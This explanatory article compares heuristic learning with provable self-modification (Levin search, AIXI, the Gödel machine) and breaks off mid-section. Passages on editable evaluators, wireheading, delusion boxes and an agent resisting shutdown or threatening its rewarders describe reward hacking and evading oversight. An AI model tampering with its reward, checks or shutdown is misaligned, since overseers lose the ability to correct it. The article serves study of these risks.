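# How an AI system could improve its own problem-solving efficiency: learned heuristics compared with exhaustive search and provable self-modification

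## How a system can spend less search on a problem

An AI system solves many problems by search, which means it produces candidate answers and tests them until one passes. It becomes a better problem solver if it reaches an acceptable answer with less search. A self-improving system achieves this through self-modification, a change it makes to its own program, stored knowledge or weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network).

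There are two broad, competing approaches. In one, the system learns heuristics, which are rules or learned functions for choosing which candidates to try first or skip, with no guarantee of being right. It also stores domain knowledge, meaning information about a class of problems that reduces the search it needs. In the other approach, the system searches the space of all programs, or of all proofs about its own code, for something better. This approach is attractive because it offers a mathematical guarantee about what the system finds. Proponents of the two approaches disagree largely about how much computation the guarantee takes and how much a system loses without it.

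### Search and its cost

In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976) split a problem into a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which recognises a solution. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A player therefore generates several moves and judges them by approximate measures, which are often wrong.

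Search effort is the computation a system uses on candidates before it finds an acceptable solution. If a plan has six steps with ten options at each step, a system that tries every sequence has 10^6, or 1,000,000, to try. A heuristic that leaves three options per step reduces the number to 3^6, or 729, which is smaller by a factor of about 1,370.

Those two totals leave out the computation the heuristic itself uses. To cut ten options to three, the system has to score all ten, and it does so at 364 points in the reduced tree (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), which makes 3,640 scorings. If scoring one option takes as much computation as testing a whole sequence, the reduced search takes the equivalent of 4,369 tests, compared with a million for the exhaustive search. The heuristic stops saving computation when scoring an option takes about 275 times as much as testing a sequence.

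The heuristic can also be wrong. Suppose only one sequence works, and the heuristic keeps the right option 95% of the time at each step, independently. The probability that it keeps the right option at all six steps is then 0.95^6, or about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, the system tries all 729 sequences it kept, finds no solution, and has to go back to the 999,271 it skipped.

A search tree with B branches at each point and a depth of D steps has B^D sequences, so three options at each point give 531,441 sequences after twelve steps. Newell and Simon stressed that a selective generator usually postpones this exponential growth without preventing it. Their evidence that selectivity matters came from chess, where programs of the time grew trees of up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Research also suggested that chess masters remember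 something like 50,000 patterns, with actions attached to them. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence behind it. They also thought brute-force chess an unpromising direction, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by combining enormous searches with hand-built chess knowledge.

Sometimes one observation removes the need to search. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chequerboard, can 31 tiles, each two squares long, cover the remaining 62 squares? A program could try every arrangement, or it could use the fact that every tile covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no covering exists. Newell and Simon cautioned, however, that the search may simply have moved from the space of coverings to the space of ways of looking at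 the board.

The same caution applies to self-improvement, because finding the improvement takes computation too. If the system with the six-step plan spent 50 million units discovering its heuristic and saves 995,631 units on each full search, it will have saved more than it spent only after 51 problems of the same kind.

### Four things a system can change

A system can change its stored knowledge, its heuristics, its solving program, or the procedure by which it looks for improvements. A search for lost keys can illustrate the differences. Suppose a woman has lost her keys in a flat with 60 places they could be, all equally likely as far as she knows. If she checks places at random and forgets which ones she has checked, she needs 60 checks on average to find them.

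A better solving program is to go through the rooms in order and never check a place twice. This lowers the average to 30.5 checks and requires no knowledge about keys. If the ten places near the front door hold the keys four times out of five, the heuristic of starting there lowers the average to about 11.5. Stored knowledge, such as a note reading "blue coat, left pocket", can reduce the search to a single check for as long as the note is true.

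The improvement procedure is how she identified the ten good places to look. Perhaps she used to rely on her memory of past searches, and now she writes down where she finds the keys each time. This doesn't shorten today's search, but she arrives at a good list sooner and notices sooner when it is out of date, so her later searches are shorter.

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification that also makes the system better at finding its next improvement. A system can do this directly by changing its improvement procedure, or indirectly by improving a solver that it uses both for ordinary problems and for improving itself. The four categories are hard to separate in practice, especially in a neural network, which stores knowledge and heuristics in the same weights with no identifiable boundary between them.

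### The acceptance test and the fixed part

For any self-improving system, it helps to identify the acceptance test and the fixed part. The acceptance test is the rule by which the system keeps or rejects a proposed change. It may rely on a formal proof, a benchmark score (a score on a set of test problems) or a record of how the change has worked out in use. The fixed part is whatever the system cannot change about itself, such as its goal, its search procedure or its evaluator, the program that automatically scores candidate solutions.

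The acceptance test matters for safety because a search for improvements finds whatever passes the test, which may not be what the designers intended. Suppose the owner of the keys keeps any new habit that shortens her searches. Giving up after five places would pass this test, even if she hadn't found the keys. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A system that modifies itself also carries the mistake forward, because the system that accepted the bad change then proposes and judges the next one.

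The test stays meaningful only if part of the system is fixed, because a system that can edit its own evaluator may find that doing so is the easiest way to get a high score. Ordinary safeguards, such as activity logs, limits on access and a way for people to stop the system, also work only while the system cannot change them. The drawback is that the system cannot improve a component it cannot change. Even components meant to be fixed may not be, since a program with wide access to the computer it runs on may be able to alter files that its designers never meant it to touch.

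### Why knowledge helps at all

Heuristics save search only if the solutions to a class of problems have something in common that a solver can detect. If solutions lie scattered at random, Newell and Simon observed, no solver can be more intelligent than another at finding them, only luckier. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a precise result of this kind. In their setting there is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is a function f that assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm looks at the candidates it has scored so far and picks a new one. Only distinct evaluations count, so an algorithm pays nothing for checking the same candidate twice. Write d for the list of scores an algorithm has collected after m evaluations. For any two algorithms a and b,

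Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. If all problems are equally probable, then, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given list of scores, and so the same average performance on any measure that depends on the scores alone. Hill climbing, which moves towards better neighbours, finds a maximum no sooner on average than hill descending, which moves towards worse ones.

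A solver can use what it has already found to guide its search only if it knows of some pattern in the possible solutions. Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each hold a 0 or a 1, with all eight combinations equally likely, and a solver is looking for 1s. It opens A and finds a 1. Of the four combinations that remain, two have a 1 in B and two have a 1 in C, so whichever box it opens next has a 50% chance of holding a 1. Now suppose A and B always match. After finding a 1 in A, a solver that knows this can open B and be certain of finding another, while opening C still gives it a 50% chance.

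The uniform assumption is plainly false for the problems people care about, as Wolpert and Macready accepted. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs, not a belief about the world. The mathematics shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it is given. It is not enough for those problems to have some structure. If the solver knows only that A and B are linked, and "always equal" is as likely as "always different", it can again do no better than chance at guessing box B. Wolpert and Macready made the general point that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only when someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm.

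Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an exact condition for the theorem to apply to a set of equally likely problems. All algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling the scores among candidates in any problem always gives another problem in the set. They argue that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if the heights on a map of mountains are shuffled, they no longer form mountains. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, add that almost all functions are nearly random, so a problem drawn uniformly will usually have no pattern to exploit. They replaced the uniform distribution with one that favours functions a short program can compute. Some algorithms then beat others, but under weak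 assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than random search. In this setting, assuming only that the world follows some program helps little, and a solver needs to know something more specific about its problems.

No method can beat exhaustive search when the solver knows nothing that favours one candidate solution over another. A six-digit lock with a randomly chosen code is an example. There are a million codes and a wrong guess rules out only itself, so any order of trying them takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If the solver learns that the owner probably used a birthday, trying the codes in numerical order becomes a poor method. Advocates of exhaustive search sometimes claim that no method can beat it at general problem solving, which is true only if "general" means that the solver has no information about the problem. Few problems outside cryptography come close to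 that. Even universal search, which runs all programs in a fixed order of priority until one solves the problem, normally favours short programs, and its generality makes its running time rise steeply with the length of the program it needs.

Often nobody can write the knowledge down in advance. This is a fair argument for exhaustive methods and against hand-coded expertise, but it is much weaker against a system that extracts the knowledge from problems it has already solved.

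The theorems are also limited in scope. Wolpert and Macready count evaluations, not running time. They also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates based on partial solutions. Many useful heuristics for planning and games work on partial solutions too.

The theorems apply to cross-validation, the ordinary way to choose between learning methods, which trains each method on part of the data, scores it on the rest and keeps the best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst instead. Averaged over all possible problems, equally weighted, this scientist does just as well as one who keeps the best. The justification for keeping the best is an assumption about how the candidate methods relate to the problems ahead, and Wolpert points out that no one has ever formalised it. A self-improving system whose acceptance test keeps a change because its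 benchmark score went up relies on the same sort of assumption at every round.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out the argument that a learner needs strong built-in preferences to learn fast, but that stronger preferences narrow what it can learn and make it more likely to settle on a mediocre answer. Critics of unlimited self-improvement conclude that any usable learner must have limited generality.

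### Early history of the idea

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that programmers write a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He estimated that writing the adult program directly would take about sixty people fifty years. Most of the improvement in his scheme comes from teaching, so it falls under stored knowledge. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference went further and listed self-improvement among seven aspects of AI to study.

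The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) repeats the argument at greater length and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

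According to the biographical memoir *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the manuscript that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction from short programs, circulated at Dartmouth stressed training sequences, in which a machine uses its earlier solutions on harder problems. Three decades later, his paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed six future milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, and gave a growth model of what might follow. It also reported that Newell and Simon had not got their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program for problems of all kinds, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program that invented heuristics, had succeeded in several fields but had failed to devise good heuristics for itself, although Lenat remained optimistic.

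By 2007, researchers had a dismissive name for the hope of unlimited self-improvement, the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that the experimental evidence so far supported the critics, but he still disagreed with them. He argued that the failures all came from systems below some threshold of learning ability, and that the scientific community as a whole shows no sign of a limit on what it can learn.

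## Levin search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXI: exhaustive search with guarantees

Universal search uses almost no knowledge of the problem, yet a theorem bounds its running time. Leonid Levin published the method in 1973. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents that act in an unknown world, and then to a much wider class of computing problems. The guarantees hold, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the program or proof the search has to find.

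### Levin search

Levin search works on problems whose answers are quick to check. Given a target x and a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers, x is their product and y is the pair of factors. Evaluating g on a proposed answer shows whether it is correct, regardless of where the answer came from.

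The method runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p, of length l(p) bits, a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the running time. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. These fractions bias the search towards short programs. They add up to no more than one if no program's code is the beginning of another's.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version for a computer that does one thing at a time:

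1. Start with a budget t of 2 steps.
2. Take all programs of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, and run each one for t × 2^(−l(p)) steps.
3. Stop if any program produces a correct answer.
4. Otherwise double t and return to step 2.

Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. The parallel search gives it one step in every 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the search needs at most about 1.05 billion steps. The sequential version gives the program 512 steps in the round with t = 2^29, which is too few, and 1,024 in the next round, which is enough. All the rounds together take about 2.15 billion steps, roughly twice as many as the parallel search.

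A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes this in about two seconds, but each extra bit doubles the time. If the program has 40 bits and still needs only 1,000 steps, the bound is nearly 13 days. At 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text, it is about 36,500 years.

Levin search is attractive in theory because the factor 2^(l(p)) depends on the program and not on x. As the instances of a problem get larger, its running time therefore grows at the same rate as that of the best program for that problem. Levin had in mind the NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles with easily checked answers for which nobody has found a fast method. If a fast method exists, Levin search matches its rate of growth on every instance that has a solution, even though nobody has discovered the method.

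Levin search doesn't get better with practice. It keeps nothing from a solved problem and begins the next one with the same programs in the same order. Some of the programs it runs are themselves better search procedures. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) made this point about a cruder variant, which gives the first program every second step, the second program half of the remaining steps, and so on. Levin search is one of the programs this variant runs, so the variant can be slower than Levin search only by a constant factor. But it can't detect that this program is a good searcher and give it more time. Solomonoff's idea of reusing earlier solutions would help, because new programs that call those solutions are shorter and so faster to find.

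### Hutter's algorithm

Many problems have no quick check. One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers), where Levin search would have to verify a very large number of wrong products. His algorithm replaces the check on answers with proofs about programs. The user supplies p\*, a program that is correct but perhaps slow, or a formal specification of the problem. The algorithm then runs three processes side by side:

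- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal logical system. It looks for any proof that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input and always finishes within a time bound t_p. It adds each such pair of program and bound to a list.
- Process B, also with 10%, calculates the listed time bounds for the input x at hand, sharing its time among them as Levin search does. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
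- Process C gets the other 80%. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then starts again for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, changing to a better program whenever B has found one, until a program finishes.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·s_p(x) + c_p,

where s_p(x) is the time it takes to calculate the bound t_p(x), and the constants d_p and c_p do not depend on x. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts in process C. In the worst case a program just fails to finish in one period and has to start again in the next, which brings C's total to four times the program's time bound. Since C has only 80% of the computer, four becomes five.

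Most of the cost is in the constants. Hutter's estimates are

d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) and c_p = 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²),

where L is the length of the proof in bits and O(L²) means some fixed multiple of L². If that multiple is 1, a proof of only 100 bits makes c_p about 10^36 steps. A real proof that two non-trivial programs always agree would be far longer.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns by the standard method takes about 2n³ steps. Nobody knows whether some method needs only about n² log n steps. If one exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm achieves the same rate of growth without anyone having to discover it. But if the constant c_p is 10^36, the algorithm cannot be faster than the standard method until the standard method needs 10^36 steps, which happens when the matrices have about 800 billion rows. Hutter called his bounds on the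 constants "tremendous". He ended the paper by asking whether asymptotically fastest programs are generally slow at practical sizes, and thought the examples so far suggested that they are.

Some of this overhead is avoidable. Process A doesn't use x, so a user who runs the same p\* on many inputs can save A's progress and incur c_p only once. Hutter also hoped that better theorem provers would replace the blind enumeration of proofs. Chedid claims to remove the additive constant, leaving a factor proportional to L². The argument looks unsound, because his algorithm reads an L-bit proof only when its budget has reached at least 2^L steps. His bound assumes that the search has stopped before the budget exceeds t_p(x), which is generally false unless the input is enormous.

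The proof requirement also excludes some good programs. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that certain problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by excluding any program without a proof, however well it performs. This rule also excludes the algorithm itself. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with the observation that the proof system cannot contain a proof of the algorithm's correctness. Such a proof would show that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

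### AIXI

AIXI applies the same exhaustive approach to an agent that must act without knowing what kind of world it is in. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the interaction as a series of cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_k. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of its rewards up to some final cycle m. AIXI chooses

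a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−l(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts e_1 to e_m when it receives the actions a_1 to a_m.

The last sum is the agent's model of the world. Every program consistent with the history is a possible world, and its weight halves with each extra bit of program length. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. It considers every sequence of future actions and percepts, averages over the percepts, and assumes it will choose the best action at each later step.

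Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter one counts for 80% and the longer for 20%. If going left earns 10 only under the shorter program, and going right earns 30 only under the longer one, the average rewards are 8 for left and 6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If it then receives no reward, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI goes right the next time.

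AIXI needs very little experience to learn. Solomonoff had proved that a predictor with these weights makes a limited total error on any computable source of data. If the shortest program for a source of bits is K bits long, the expected squared errors over all time sum to at most about 0.35 × K, plus a constant. Hutter showed that AIXI's predictions converge in a similar way for the actions it actually takes. A description of the world in the first percept reduces K to the number of bits needed to specify what the description leaves out. Domain knowledge therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but not the computation per step.

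Good predictions don't guarantee good actions. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward in every later cycle or never gets one, and nothing indicates which action leads to which outcome. No agent can do well both in this world and in the version with the outcomes swapped. In another example, exactly one of N actions earns a reward, and in the worst case any agent makes N − 1 mistakes before finding it, as with the random lock code. Hutter therefore presented AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expected to hold. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

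### The time-bounded version and its cost

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the last sum depends on whether programs ever produce their next output, and no general method can determine that. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits proof length to L, program length to l and time per cycle to t. It searches over complete agents, each of which proposes an action and estimates the future reward it will earn.

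AIXItl first generates every string of L bits and keeps those that prove that some agent program never overestimates its reward, as measured by AIXI's own weighted average. It then discards programs longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. The proofs prevent a simple form of reward hacking, in which a program would be selected just for printing the largest number.

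Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the three limits, when agents are compared by their justified estimates. Setup takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l. The table shows the resulting times for very small programs and proofs, assuming 10^18 steps per second and constant factors of 1.

| Method | Assumed size | Steps | Time |
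|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 20-bit program, 1,000 steps | 1.05 × 10^9 | a billionth of a second |
| Levin search | 100-bit program, 1,000 steps | 1.3 × 10^33 | 40 million years |
| Hutter's algorithm, constant c_p only | 100-bit proof | 1.0 × 10^36 | 32 billion years |
| AIXItl, one action | 100-bit programs, a million steps each | 1.3 × 10^36 | 40 billion years |
| AIXItl, setup | 200-bit proofs | 6.4 × 10^64 | 2 × 10^39 years |

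A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too little for any useful agent. The proofs would have to be much longer than the programs they describe, so realistic values of L are far above 200. Hutter also noted that an agent may act well but be unable to justify a high estimate, or its proof may exceed the length limit. Another weakness he listed is that AIXItl can switch between agents from one cycle to the next, which works badly when one agent has to continue another's plan, as in the middle of a chess game.

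None of these methods improves its own search procedure. AIXI learns about its environment, and AIXItl and Hutter's algorithm can keep the proofs they have found. But the order in which they examine proofs and programs is fixed, so solving earlier problems does not shorten the search for the next proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber criticised fixed proof searchers for this reason and designed the Gödel machine so that it could rewrite its own proof searcher.

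Hutter argued that AIXI had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". That fairly describes what he achieved, but those questions are the ones that matter for a system trying to spend less computation on each problem. Hutter agreed that a practical system should have special-purpose methods from the start.

### Approximations and Self-AIXI

In 2010, Joel Veness and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. It replaces the sum over all programs with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. It also replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of possible futures. These changes sacrifice universality, since the agent can model only worlds that depend on a limited amount of recent history.

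Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues depart further from exhaustive search in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. They observe that AIXI discards its planning after each step and starts again. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour and plans only one step ahead. It estimates the total reward for each available action, assuming it will then behave as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. By its own estimates, this action is at least as good as what it would have done on average. The self-predictor then learns from the choice, so the next estimate assumes the slightly improved behaviour.

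Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among its self-predictor's candidates, and its shortfall must not be much larger after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that the second condition usually holds. Self-AIXI is still incomputable in its universal form.

They also tested the idea by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW. The original agent chooses random moves when it simulates possible futures, and the modified agent chooses moves that are likely according to its self-predictor. Both ran for 10,000 steps in five small environments with 500 simulations per decision. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

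| Environment | MC-AIXI-CTW | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues regard the last two results as ties. The evidence is thin because they ran each agent only once per environment. They also held the number of simulations constant, not the total computation, and the self-predictor requires additional computation. Still, the modified agent got more out of the same number of simulations because it had learned a heuristic for choosing which moves to simulate. The researchers were trying to make universal search practical.

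### Wireheading and the delusion box

AIXI's formula adds up the numbers that arrive on the reward channel, whatever produces them. If the agent can control that channel directly, it may receive more reward by doing so than by performing its task, a problem called wireheading. Suppose the agent has 1,000 cycles left and its task yields an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, for a total of 600. If it can instead spend 100 cycles tampering with the channel, with no reward during that time, and then receive 1 in every remaining cycle, its total is 900. The formula favours tampering once the agent has learned enough about the world to predict this outcome.

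In 2003, Hutter expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He saw this risk as a general problem with intelligent machines, not a defect specific to AIXI. He was more optimistic about direct tampering. He thought AIXI would probably resist it, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help the agent survive.

This reply depends on tampering being dangerous for the agent. If people notice the tampering and switch the agent off after 500 cycles, it collects only 400, and honest work is better. But the agent would do better still by tampering and preventing the shutdown. An operator who relies on the threat of shutdown therefore gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down.

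Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the problem more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before it receives them, and compared how four kinds of agent would use it. A reward maximiser uses the box to give itself the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations can fake those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its percepts can make them trivial to predict. Only an agent that seeks new information has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it has written itself. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change, and concluded that the reward maximiser would then behave like an agent whose only task is to survive.

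One reply is to change what the agent maximises. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its percepts and then apply its utility function to the model. An agent designed to keep a room warm would gain nothing by faking the thermometer reading, because its model would still contain a cold room. This seems the right direction, but someone then has to write a utility function that specifies what counts as the room, or as human welfare, in a model the agent has not yet built and whose form nobody knows in advance.

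### An agent outside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. In AIXI's formula, the agent's actions likewise affect the world, but nothing in the world can alter the procedure that chooses them.

This is hard to fix because AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if a second AIXI is part of the environment, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment. The convergence theorems assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, so they no longer apply.

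This is a serious gap for self-improvement. A real system might damage its own hardware or rewrite its own code, and AIXI cannot represent either as a change to itself. It could learn from falling rewards that certain actions are harmful, but Hutter acknowledged that this may come too late for a robot, which can work perfectly until its battery dies and then cannot learn any more.

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together, as one sequence from a single source. Wyeth and Hutter tested this variant in perhaps the simplest possible world, where each percept copies the last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never reliably learns the copying rule. A standard correction, which rescales the predictions so that their probabilities add up to one, solves the problem in every deterministic world. It is not known whether the correction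 also works in worlds with chance. The proof of failure relies on action sequences chosen by an adversary, which the agent itself might never produce, so it does not show that the agent would fail in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider possible worlds that include agents like itself. But this agent still has unlimited computation, so it gains nothing from more efficient code, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

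### Bad priors

AIXI's weights depend on the programming language in which the programs are written. This dependence can be disastrous for an agent that acts, as Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They showed how to choose a language that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy for as long as that policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold. Hutter had described the dependence as slight in 2003, which is reasonable for prediction, because changing the language adds only a constant to the error bound.

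Suppose the policy is to do nothing. The chosen language gives a very short program, and so 99% of the weight, to a world in which the first attempt to do anything else ends all reward for ever. In the real world, doing nothing earns 0.1 per cycle and acting would earn 1. AIXI calculates that acting is worth 1% of 1, or 0.01, which is less than 0.1, so it does nothing. Both worlds produce the same percepts as long as it does nothing, so experience never changes the weights, and AIXI stays idle for ever while behaving optimally by its own formula.

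In the same work, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's earlier theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

Defenders can reply that the bad languages are contrived and that nobody would choose one by accident. That's plausible, but there is no agreed formal definition of a "natural" choice, so the guarantee now depends on the designer's judgement. Another reply is to make the agent explore, as several variants of AIXI do. Some of them provably approach the best possible behaviour in the long run, but Catt and colleagues report that agents meeting the strongest versions of this standard also die with certainty. An agent that keeps testing whether actions are fatal will eventually try one that is. Both the idle agent and the reckless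 one must either rely on prior knowledge about dangerous actions or find out by experience. People usually rely on domain knowledge from someone else.

### What a precise definition makes provable

Researchers could prove these failures because AIXI has an exact definition. Leike and Hutter's result about idle agents required no experiment, and it holds for every agent that satisfies the formula with such a prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, treats universal AI of this kind as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes it as well understood. It is useful as a standard for comparing agents, but the theorems apply to a real system only if the system satisfies their assumptions.

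Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its predictions of its own behaviour, and Catt and colleagues argue that this makes the agent easier to interpret and verify. They also suggest using large language models as practical predictors, but acknowledge that the guarantees about performance and interpretability no longer hold when a black-box predictor replaces exact Bayesian inference.

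## The Gödel machine: self-rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that can rewrite all of its own software, including the proof searcher, which is fixed in Hutter's algorithms. The Gödel machine makes a change only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

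Requiring a proof is attractive for safety because it rules out changes that merely look good in trials, but it may also rule out most useful changes.

### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the outside world and doesn't have to be good. It could be an ordinary learning algorithm, or even AIXItl. The searcher looks for proofs about the machine itself, starting from axioms, which are statements it treats as true without proof. The designers supply axioms about:

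- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the environment, such as the probability distributions its responses might follow
- the cost of each instruction and the reward attached to particular inputs
- the machine's own initial code and memory
- the utility function, a formula that assigns a number to outcomes and so defines what the machine is to maximise
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

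A machine can hold a full description of itself without circularity, since a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, t is the current time step and T is the last one. Computation uses up time in which the machine could be earning rewards, so this formula takes account of the cost of thinking. Designers could choose another formula, such as the reward in the worst case.

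The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in memory. It therefore cannot insert an invalid step, and checking a finished proof takes little work. Memory includes sensor readings, so a proof can use evidence from the outside world.

### The target theorem and the search for it

While it builds a proof, the searcher also writes a candidate program, switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only if it has proved a target theorem of the form

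u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)).

If switchbit is set to 1, the machine runs switchprog at time t₁; otherwise it continues with the current program, which keeps searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the machine needs time to check the theorem and switch over. Switchprog can then overwrite everything except the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input store.

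Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine rewrite itself once it has proved that the change makes nothing worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the route later. Limited changes like this are often easier to justify than complete rewrites.

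Hutter's algorithms go through proofs in order of length. A Gödel machine instead tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. It divides its time among them by Levin search. In phase i, each technique w runs for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, where P(w) is a probability set in advance that represents the searcher's bias.

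Suppose the programming language has 64 instructions and a technique consists of five of them, so P(w) is 64^(−5), or 2^(−30). If the technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it succeeds in phase 40, where it gets 1,024 steps. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, so the 40 phases together take at most about 2.2 trillion steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes them within about 37 minutes.

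### What "optimal" means here

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes a formal utility function and consistent axioms. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, the utility of running the rewriting program (switchprog) immediately is higher than that of waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short. If switchbit stays at 0, the search continues, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later and the time needed to find it. If waiting for a better rewrite had higher utility, the target theorem would be false, so the machine could not prove it.

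Suppose a machine has a life of 1,000 steps and its solver earns 1 unit per step. At step 100 it finds rewrite A, which earns 2 units per step but ends the search. If it kept searching, it would find rewrite B at step 300, which earns 5 units per step. Rewrite A is worth 900 × 2 = 1,800 units, while waiting for B is worth 200 × 1 + 700 × 5 = 3,700, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for A. Installing A's solver and continuing the search would be worth even more, 200 × 2 + 700 × 5 = 3,900.

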